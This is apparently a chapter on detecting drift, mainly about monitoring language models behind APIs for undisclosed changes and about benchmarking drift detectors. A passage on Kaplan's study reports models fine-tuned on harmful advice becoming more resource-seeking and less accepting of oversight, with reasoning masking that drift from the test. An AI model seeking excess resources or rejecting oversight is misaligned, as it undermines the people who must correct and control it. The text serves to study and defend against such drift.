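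### Borrowing a method from ecology

ProDrift bases its window size on the number of distinct runs observed. In *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025) also estimate how much behaviour hasn't yet appeared in the window. They use a method that ecologists developed to estimate how many species live in an area from a limited number of sightings. Each activity, pair of activities or whole trace can count as a species. If many species have appeared only once, others probably haven't appeared at all.

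Suppose a window contains the activities A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C and E. It has nine events and five species. Two species, D and E, occur once (f<sub>1</sub> = 2), and two, B and C, occur twice (f<sub>2</sub> = 2). The Chao1 formula estimates the total number of species as

5 + f<sub>1</sub>²/(2f<sub>2</sub>) = 5 + 4/4 = 6

so the window has probably missed one. A related formula estimates coverage, the probability that the next event belongs to a species already in the window. For a window of n events, it is

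1 − (f<sub>1</sub>/n) × (1 − 2f<sub>2</sub>/[(n − 1)f<sub>1</sub> + 2f<sub>2</sub>])

which gives 82% here. The method keeps adding events until coverage reaches a threshold, then closes the window and starts another.

Imenkamp and colleagues use coverage instead of the share of species found because noise affects it less. A garbled event that occurs only once makes it seem that there are more species to find. If garbled events keep arriving, the window may never look complete, but their effect on coverage shrinks as the window grows. In very short windows, estimated coverage can be too high. If a window contains only A, A, B and B, no activity has occurred just once, so the estimate is 100% even if the process has 20 activities.

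The method adjusts the coverage threshold by looking for the point where a longer window adds little, but the user still has to set the smoothing factor, decay rate and minimum threshold for this calculation. Imenkamp and colleagues say that a smoothing factor of 0.2 and a decay rate of 0.1 work for any data, but they don't report how the results change with other values.

In a simulated gradual drift towards a more complex process, the average window grew from 9.3 events before the drift to 11.3 during it and 13.3 afterwards. On the first 2,000 events of a hospital's log of sepsis cases, the windows averaged 14.5 events but ranged from 4 to 118. Imenkamp and colleagues built a process model from each window and scored how well it described the data. The average F-score was 0.76 with the best of three definitions of a species, compared with 0.61 for fixed windows of 20 events and 0.62 for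 windows that ended at a particular activity. These scores measure the quality of the process models, not the accuracy of drift alarms, so it is still unclear whether the method would improve a detector.

Coverage is best treated as a minimum requirement for a detector's window. A window that misses half of the normal behaviour is a poor reference, because ordinary traces will look new. But a window can contain every kind of behaviour and still be far too short to measure how common each kind is. If a process has two equally common branches, both will usually appear within the first few traces, but detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in one branch's share takes about 940 traces.

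## Monitoring a language model behind an API

Suppose the owner of the spam filter replaces it with a rented language model. The owner's software sends each message and a model name to a provider's API (application programming interface) and gets an answer back. The provider can change what runs under that name without telling anyone. It may retrain the model's weights, store them at lower precision to save money, move to other hardware, or edit the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a faulty update for the third.

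Sending the same request every hour rules out differences in the mail as a cause, but the answer can vary even when nothing has changed.

### Why answers vary without a change

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that answers from APIs vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and so should give the same answer to the same prompt every time.

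The lab gives the main reason in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. A provider processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the batch size affects the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

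LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) counts the different outputs in 50 trials of the same prompt. With ordinary settings, the simplest test produced three or four different outputs, and one of the harder tests produced up to 18. With software that keeps the calculations the same for every batch, each test produced only one output. Such software would make monitoring much easier, but only the provider can install it.

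### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them. These vary between identical requests too, but they carry far more information than the chosen token. For example, if the probability of one token falls from 60% to 58%, an owner who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 23,000 answers per window to detect the change, according to the earlier formula for comparing two proportions. The token's log probability falls by 0.034, and if it normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 30 answers per window are enough.

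Chauvin and colleagues use this in a method they call log probability tracking:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for a single token of output with its log probabilities. Repeat this N times in each of the two periods.
2. Average each token's log probability over the N answers from each period. If an answer's list leaves out a token, use the lowest value in that list, because the missing value can't be higher.
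3. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic, S, is the mean of these differences.
4. Find the p-value with an ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the 2N answers between the two periods.

For example, if three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the reference window and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 in the detection window, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and S is 0.2.

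A single-letter prompt can reveal changes in a model that sorts mail, because retraining or lower precision usually alters all the weights, which shifts the probabilities even for an unrelated prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest was only about 1% better than the shortest.

To measure sensitivity, they built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model, some by fine-tuning (further training) on 1 to 512 examples and others by removing some of the weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models and compared their method with two others. The first repeatedly sends the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the second, Model Equality Testing, compares the wording of longer answers. Each test used ten answers per prompt from each version. Here, the AUC measures how well the test statistic separates altered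 models from unaltered ones.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so log probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. The costs are for one answer to each prompt every hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. At that rate, collecting ten new answers takes ten hours, so the alarm isn't immediate.

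The methods differed more on small changes. To reach an AUC of 0.9, Model Equality Testing needed half of the weights to be removed, the algebra questions needed a sixteenth, and log probability tracking needed a thousandth or less. Log probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

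These tests probably had less noise than tests of a real API would. Chauvin and colleagues mixed their prompts with simulated traffic, but they ran the models on their own machines, whereas a provider may send successive requests to different hardware.

### A field study of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for up to several months in 2025. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the prompt "x" and calculated S by comparing the latest 24 answers with the 24 before them. They calculated the running mean and standard deviation of S over 100 values, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean.

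This rule is so strict because the study ran about 375,000 hourly tests, a combined 42.8 years of monitoring across all endpoints. At the common 5% significance level, chance would have produced about 19,000 false alarms, many of them in clusters, and at the 0.1% level about 375.

The figure of 12 standard deviations doesn't by itself give a false alarm rate, because the rate depends on how S is distributed. If S followed a normal distribution, a value that far above the mean would practically never occur by chance. But the noise in an API needn't be normal, and the only limit that holds for every distribution is that at most one value in 145 lies that far above the mean. That limit would allow almost 2,600 false alarms in 375,000 tests, though the true number is surely far lower.

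The rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The table shows the providers with at least 2.5 years of monitoring.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Years of monitoring | Changes per year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
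| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 19 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The published weights are fixed, but each company that serves them uses its own hardware, software and precision, and any of these can change the answers. The count is high partly because most of the monitoring covered companies that serve open models, but the rate was higher too. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 years of monitoring, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate.

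Nobody knows how many of the 37 alarms were correct. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 alarms were probably duplicates, since they appeared on both the free and paid versions of a model. In another case, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

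It is also unclear how many changes the rule missed. An S of 1.0 means the probability of a typical token has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. Many of the small alterations in TinyChange probably wouldn't move S that far, so the AUC of 0.915 doesn't measure how sensitive the field study was. The rule is also poor at detecting slow changes because the reference window slides.

The rule can also miss short faults. If S between the old and new behaviour is 2.0, a fault has to last about 12 hours to reach the threshold.

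Anyone who copies the rule should leave the latest day out of the running mean and standard deviation. A value can't be more than 10 standard deviations above the mean of 100 values that include it. Leaving out only the latest value isn't enough, because S rises for 24 hours after a sudden change and the earlier part of the rise inflates the standard deviation. S would then be less than 4 standard deviations above the mean when it peaks, however large the change.

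The largest practical obstacle is access to log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that answered Chauvin and colleagues on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also hinder the method unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the prompt "x" and return stored values.

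### Tests that need only the text

When an API returns only text, the owner can compare the wording of many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, take two sets of answers to the same prompts. For each pair of answers, they count the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the sets is

(average matches within set 1) + (average matches within set 2) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

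If two answers from the same set match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different sets match at 10, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If the model hasn't changed, the expected distance is zero, but the measured distance varies around that, so the threshold is set by simulating an unchanged model or by shuffling the answers.

With 25 prompts, an average of ten answers each and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with reduced precision or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It detected a fine-tuned model more than half the time after 42 training steps.

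In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models from nine providers. An endpoint failed if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published model. Eleven failed, including every endpoint at Perplexity. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, but according to the paper he did the work at Stanford and nobody shared the results with the company before publication.

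An audit like this checks whether a provider serves the model it advertises. To find changes over time, the owner can use the API's own earlier answers as the reference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, which an auditor could mistake for a different model. Comparing the API with its own past avoids this problem. If the provider later switches software, the owner would want an alarm, because the service has changed.

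The same paper found that the test almost never detected reduced precision in a small model. Its power was usually close to 5%, no better than random guessing at a 5% false alarm rate. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that reduced precision was fairly easy to detect. Differences in prompts and answer length may explain the gap, so an owner should try the test on a deliberately altered model before relying on it.

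*DiFR* (2025) describes one test for an owner who has a copy of the model. The test takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the owner's copy, then checks how highly the copy ranks the tokens that the API chose.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) makes text-only monitoring much cheaper by using prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost tied. These prompts are called border inputs. A model gives each token a score, and at temperature T the odds of one token over another are e<sup>gap/T</sup>, where the gap is the difference between their scores. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is hard to notice. At 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If one token is clearly ahead from the start, a low temperature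 instead hides small changes, because the answer stays the same.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and the varying batches produce many near enough for this purpose. The method, B3IT, finds and uses them as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Send each border input 50 times to record its normal mix of answers.
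3. At each later check, send five border inputs three times each and compare the answers with the normal mix.

The simplest comparison raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. With three answers and two equally likely tokens, all three answers are the same a quarter of the time, so this rule would often give false alarms. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore measured how much of the mix of tokens had changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged this over the five prompts. On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

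They then monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one of these alarms. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Two more alarms, on a DeepSeek model at other providers, may relate to a similar replacement. This is better evidence than the earlier field study had, but most of the alarms remain unconfirmed.

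Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies applied different rules to different endpoints, and a rate based on eight events is very uncertain. The threshold of 0.5 also seems high. If a border input has two equally likely answers and a small update makes the model always give one of them, the distance is exactly 0.5. The rule may therefore have missed many of the small changes that border inputs reveal best.

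B3IT can't monitor every endpoint either. It found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints, and some of those required paying for the model to reason before it answered. At two endpoints, the provider hid the reasoning, so the first token of output wasn't visible.

### Repeating a benchmark

All these methods show only that something has changed. A benchmark of questions with known answers can also show whether the model has got better or worse. The best-known example is from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%.

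Chauvin and colleagues point out in their work on log probabilities that the two versions were explicitly different. People often cite the result as a model that changed under a fixed name, and Chishti and colleagues write that it happened without any version change. It is better evidence of how much an update can alter behaviour than of undisclosed drift. A fall in directly runnable code also doesn't prove that the code got worse, because a model that starts adding explanations around good code would fail the same test.

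In a later comparison, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API model name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the result as a reversal in the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations. Two measurements can't show when the change happened or how much the balance normally varies.

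Regular benchmarks would show both, but they are expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Small sets of questions are cheaper, but their results are easy to misread. Chishti and colleagues gave several Claude models 25 programming tasks, three to five times each. On one database task, Claude Sonnet 4's code passed every test one day and failed a test the next, which they take as a sign of a hidden change. But they also saw the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another. If a task fails 10% of the time, it will by chance pass all five runs one day and fail at least one of five the next about 24% of the time. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody has worked out how many runs such a test needs.

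### Measuring a change in disposition

In a study from October 2026, Kaplan deals with this by measuring the study's own noise. The study covers what Kaplan calls a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being switched off. One set of 30 questions tests whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, and another 30 test whether it accepts human oversight. Each question comes in six wordings. A third set contains 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies the answers, and drift is the change in the percentage of acceptable answers.

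Kaplan first checked that the measurement gives zero when a model hasn't changed. Forty versions of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered every question twice. On the resource questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rounds excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and only 2% to 16% from the classifier, so adding questions would improve the measurement more than using a better classifier would.

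The table gives the study's figures, in percentage points, for the smallest drift it would detect 80% of the time in each of three typical comparisons.

| Model | Seeking resources | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

Qwen with reasoning gives an acceptable answer to about 95% of the resource questions, so its results vary little and the test can detect small drifts. The set of harmful requests is too small to be of much use, because the test would often miss a fall in a model's refusal rate from 90% to 75%.

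Kaplan then caused drift deliberately by fine-tuning the models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful and reasoning was switched off, Qwen's rate of acceptable answers to the resource questions was 30 percentage points lower than that of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched on, the difference was 1.2 points, which is within the noise. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the drift.

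A provider could therefore expose a hidden change just by shortening the model's reasoning, so the application's owner should run the test at every reasoning setting the application uses. Kaplan did not test provider updates or large commercial models, so it is unknown whether reasoning also hides drift in those. Moving the same model to another server shifted some results by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest drift the test can detect. The owner can't control which server answers an API request, so the test's resolution is probably worse there than in the table.

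### Faults that providers found late

Even providers, who can inspect their own systems, don't always notice changes quickly. Anthropic's Claude models had several overlapping faults in 2025. According to *Model output quality* (2025), one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August. Another affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic opened a public incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared, and said that detailed reports from users helped it find the causes.

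The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the decline at first looked like normal variation.

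At their peak, the faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The rule from the 189-endpoint study would probably have missed this, even with access to log probabilities. At that rate, about 4 of the 24 answers in a day are bad, and the averages move by only 16% of the difference between good and bad answers. For S to reach 1.0, that difference would have to be more than 6, so the probability of a typical token would have to change by a factor of about 500. A fault that affects only some requests is easier to find by looking for individual strange answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, a monitor needs 18 requests when 16% of answers are bad and about 300 when 1% are.

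In 2026, Anthropic had a different kind of problem with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes:

| Change | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| System prompt instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April |

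The company made the first and third changes on purpose but misjudged their effects. It began to investigate complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

Anthropic had tested the instruction to write shorter answers for several weeks and found no harm. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation. If that means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, detecting it reliably would take about 7,150 answers per window by the earlier formula. Running the same tasks before and after the change would reduce that number, but a few dozen test prompts would still have missed the drop.

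None of these three changes affected the API. An owner who used Claude Code but sent test prompts directly to the API would have seen nothing wrong, so test requests need to go through the same product, with the same settings, as the real work. Even then, the tests might have missed the deleted reasoning, because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. To catch it, a test would have had to start a task, wait for over an hour and then continue it for several turns. Xie argues that monitors should follow whole interactions instead of separate pairs of prompts and answers.

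## Testing a detector and following up its alarms

An owner can test a monitor before relying on it by planting changes in recorded data and running the monitor on that data. The test measures the monitor's false alarm rate, the share of changes it misses and its detection delay.

### Running the test

The test has three steps:

1. Replay a record of unchanged behaviour in its original order. Every alarm is false, so this gives the mean time between false alarms.
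2. Plant a change of known size and speed at a random point in the record and run the detector again. Repeat this from many starting points, with several sizes of change, to measure misses and delays.
3. Repeat both steps with different thresholds and window sizes.

For a language model, the owner can create unchanged data by asking the same model every question twice, as Kaplan did.

To plant a sudden rise in the spam filter's error rate from 10% to 15%, the owner can turn each correct result after the chosen point into an error with a probability of 5/90, or 5.6%. For a gradual rise, the owner can increase that probability from zero to 5.6% over 1,000 messages. Errors planted this way are independent, but real faults often cause runs of errors, so a realistic fault is worth planting too. For example, the owner can run the recorded messages through a copy of the filter that ignores the last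 paragraph.

The number of runs limits the precision of the results. With 50 runs, a measured detection rate of 80% could easily be off by 11 percentage points. With 400 runs, the margin is about 4 points.

The third step is necessary because a detector's results depend heavily on its settings. The table gives approximate figures at four thresholds for the CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

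| Messages between false alarms | Delay, rise to 15% | Delay, rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 310 | 55 |
| 100,000 | 490 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 680 | 110 |

Testing this detector at only one threshold would be misleading, because the lowest threshold detects changes quickly but raises more false alarms, while the highest raises fewer but takes longer. A fair comparison of two detectors needs the whole curve of delay against false alarm rate for each, or at least their delays at the same false alarm rate.

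### Matching alarms to changes

Even a good detector raises its alarm some time after the change, so a test needs an interval after each change within which an alarm counts as correct. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) defines two measures using an interval of W observations. The detected change rate is the share of changes with at least one alarm in their interval. The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that fall outside every interval.

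The same alarms can score well or badly depending on W. Suppose a test stream changes at messages 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000, and a detector raises alarms at 5,400, 10,700, 12,800, 15,300 and 20,900. The F-score is 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed changes).

| Matching interval | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed changes | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
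| 250 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 500 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |

If an alarm comes just after the interval ends, it counts as a false alarm and the change counts as missed. With an interval of 500, the detector would have scored 0.50 instead of 0.44 without the alarm at 10,700. The choice of interval can affect published results just as much, as with the two tolerances that Lu, Chen and Poon used on noisy business process logs.

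If the interval is very long, many alarms will count as correct by chance. If W were 4,000 in this example, the intervals would cover 80% of the stream after the first change, so about 80% of alarms raised at random in that part would count as correct. The owner should set W to the longest delay at which an alarm would still be useful, and should also report the delays.

Sources also differ on where the interval starts and ends. Cerqueira and colleagues let it start before the recorded date of a change, because an event that causes drift can show up in the data early. For planted changes, which cannot show up early, they start it at the change itself. For gradual drift, they count the permitted delay from the end of the transition, while Iovine and colleagues count it from the start. If a transition takes 2,500 observations and the permitted delay is also 2,500, an alarm 4,000 observations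 after the start is correct under the first rule but false under the second.

A test needs a rule for counting repeated alarms for the same change. Suppose a detector finds one of four changes, raises nine alarms in that change's interval and raises one false alarm elsewhere. If every alarm in the interval counts as a correct detection, recall is 9/(9 + 3) = 75% and precision is 90%. If the nine count as one, recall is 25% and precision is 50%. Cerqueira and colleagues report both kinds of recall and call the second "episode recall". Iovine and colleagues count the first alarm in an interval as correct and leave the repeats out of the score. Counting the nine as one better reflects what the detector can find, but the owner still has to deal with nine alarms, so the test results should also include the number of alarms per change.

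*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) describes two measures that don't need an arbitrary interval: the average distance from each alarm to the nearest change, and the average distance from each change to the nearest alarm. In the example, these are 900 and 575 messages. However, both measures reward an alarm shortly before a planted change, which can only be luck.

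### Why one number isn't enough

A detector can find every change with no delay by raising an alarm after every observation, and it can avoid all false alarms by never raising one. Haug and colleagues therefore insist on combining these measures. The average delay usually covers only the changes that the detector found, so a detector can also improve its average by missing all the difficult ones.

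Combined scores can also mislead. The mean time ratio divides the mean time between false alarms by the mean delay and multiplies the result by the share of changes found. It is undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so the most reliable detectors get no score. A detector that finds very few changes can also score well. In the test by Iovine and colleagues on gradual drifts, DDM had the best ratio with naive Bayes, 29.6 against 10.4 for ADWIN, although it missed the most drifts. With a Hoeffding tree, DDM's ratio was 1.1, the worst of the three detectors tested.

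Iovine and colleagues propose a different score:

M<sub>1</sub> = share of changes found × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − mean delay / longest permitted delay)

A detector that never raises an alarm scores zero, and one that always does scores close to zero if the stream has long stable stretches. However, M<sub>1</sub> depends even more on the matching interval than the F-score does. The five alarms in the example score 0.06 with an interval of 500, 0.34 with 1,000 and 0.57 with 2,000. The same four alarms are correct at 1,000 and 2,000, but the score rises because their delays are a smaller fraction of the permitted delay.

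Precision, the F-score and M<sub>1</sub> also depend on how often the test stream changes. Suppose a detector finds every change and raises one false alarm per 10,000 messages. Its precision is 67% on a test stream that changes every 5,000 messages, with one false alarm for every two real ones, but only 9% on a real filter that changes every 100,000 messages, with ten false alarms for every real one. Test streams usually change far more often than owners expect a deployed model to. The mean time between false alarms and the delay for a given size of change therefore better indicate how a detector will perform in use.

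### Results from three benchmarks

In June 2026, Cerqueira and colleagues published a comparison of 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including electricity prices, forest cover, weather and gas sensor readings. They shuffled each dataset, planted one change between 50% and 80% of the way through, and repeated this 50 times. They used four kinds of change: removing rows in which one feature was above its median, rearranging the columns, making one class rarer, and relabelling one class as another. Most of the detectors monitored the errors of a Hoeffding tree that kept learning. The table gives average F-scores for sudden changes.

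| Detector | Rows removed | Columns rearranged | Class made rarer | Class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ABCD, on errors | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ABCD, on inputs | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

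The two best detectors overall were SEED, which is related to ADWIN, and STEPD, which compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy. Even so, SEED averaged only 0.38 over the four kinds of change. ABCD, applied to the inputs, almost always detected rearranged columns but never a relabelled class, as expected, since it doesn't use labels.

Gradual changes were harder for most detectors, and a detector could rank first by F-score even when most of its alarms were false. GMA, which averages errors with more weight on recent ones, ranked first when rows disappeared gradually. It found every change, but only 7% of its alarms were correct. The matching intervals covered about 11% of an average dataset, so alarms at random moments would probably have been correct at least as often.

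To tune each detector, Cerqueira and colleagues tried 30 random settings on six datasets and tested the best one on the seventh. This is fairer than tuning and testing on the same data, and it reflects the situation of an owner who has to choose settings before seeing the stream. Tuning improved the median F-score of most detectors. Much of STEPD's success came from tuning, but SEED did not improve. This may be partly because 30 tries could cover most of STEPD's 36 possible settings but only about 4% of SEED's 700.

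Page–Hinkley did badly with any settings, but Cerqueira and colleagues got mixed results when they tested it with other models. When they relabelled a class in the electricity data, it scored 0.02 on the errors of a Hoeffding tree but 0.78 on those of OzaBoost, which combines several models. The second score was close to SEED's 0.82. This casts doubt on their view that Page–Hinkley's poor results are a sign of fundamental limitations.

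The framework that Iovine and colleagues published in November 2026 deals with this dependence by using a deliberately simple model, which divides the input space into a grid and predicts the most common recent class in each cell. They ran each detector with nine versions of this model, with different window lengths and grid sizes. Gradual drifts were again the hardest to detect. SEED's scores varied little between versions of the model, while DDM's varied more. No detector was best on every measure. Page–Hinkley and DDM, for example, were slow but raised few false alarms, and their overall scores were competitive.

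The two frameworks' results for Page–Hinkley therefore conflict. They used different models, data, scores and settings, so the cause can't be identified. Because Iovine and colleagues did no tuning, their ranking partly reflects the default settings.

The other comparison from June 2026, by Khan and Sadaoui, covered 15 methods on six artificial and two real datasets. With Hoeffding trees that retrained after each alarm, all six window-based detectors had an average AUC of 0.68, while an adaptive random forest reached 0.83. The forest is a complete learning system with many trees, so its higher AUC is weak evidence that it detects drift better. On four of the artificial datasets, the classifiers paired with window-based detectors had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.54, which is close to guessing. Retraining evidently didn't produce a working classifier on those datasets, so they can't be used to tell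 which detector was better. Khan and Sadaoui used default settings, so they didn't test the effect of tuning.

### When regular alarms do as well

Many studies judge a detector by how accurate a model becomes when it retrains after each alarm. Albert Bifet argued against this in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). He showed that a procedure that detects nothing can also improve accuracy, because neighbouring observations resemble each other. According to Komorniczak's summary of the experiment, rebuilding the classifier each time a fixed number of observations had arrived gave better accuracy than any detector tested.

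Gower-Winter and colleagues later compared regular restarts with detectors, and the result depended heavily on the data. The table gives the accuracy of naive Bayes, and of a rule that repeats the previous example's correct label, on four of their streams.

| Method | Electricity | Forest cover | Insects, sudden drift | Insects, incremental drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous label | 84.8% | 91.4% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
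| Never reset | 76.3% | 56.6% | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| Reset after DDM alarms | 82.4% | 79.3% | 61.2% | 52.5% |
| Reset after ADWIN alarms | 82.3% | 71.4% | 63.2% | 52.6% |
| Reset every 60 observations | 86.3% | 81.5% | 54.2% | 39.2% |

On the electricity and forest data, the previous label predicts the next one very well, and a model that remembers at most 60 observations benefits from this whether or not anything has changed. The previous label is a poor predictor on the insect data, where 60 observations are probably too few to learn to distinguish six classes. Resetting after alarms worked much better there than regular resets. Regular resets can therefore match real detectors on some popular datasets, but not all.

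Komorniczak tested the link between accuracy and detection more directly, with a detector that raised alarms at random. On 500 artificial streams with 3 to 25 sudden drifts each, runs with higher accuracy tended to have fewer missed changes but more false alarms. This is likely because an unnecessary alarm lowers accuracy only slightly when the model retrains on similar data, while extra alarms make it more likely that one will follow a real change. For two of the seven stream-generating programs, accuracy was almost unrelated to any measure of detection, because the drifts hardly affected the classifier.

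Anyone who claims that a detector improves a model should therefore also compare it with resets at regular intervals. Alarms at regular intervals are a similar baseline for detection. If a change counts as found when an alarm falls within its matching interval of 1,000 messages, an alarm every 5,000 messages finds 20% of randomly timed changes. A detector that raises the same number of alarms should find far more.

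### Confirming and dating the change

When a detector in use raises an alarm, the owner first has to find out whether anything has changed. In the earlier example, there are ten false alarms for every real change, so an alarm has only a one in eleven chance of being real. The owner needs fresh data to check, because the messages that triggered the alarm will show an unusually high error rate whether or not anything has changed.

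Suppose the owner checks the next 440 messages and treats the change as confirmed if the filter gets at least 57 wrong. An unchanged filter with a 10% error rate makes that many errors about 2% of the time, and one whose error rate has risen to 15% makes that many about 90% of the time. If one alarm in eleven was real before this check, about four in five of the confirmed alarms are real. At 100 messages a day the check takes over four days, so for a slow stream it may be better to relabel the recent messages by hand while waiting. With a language model behind an API, the owner can resend the test prompts many times and get an answer within minutes.

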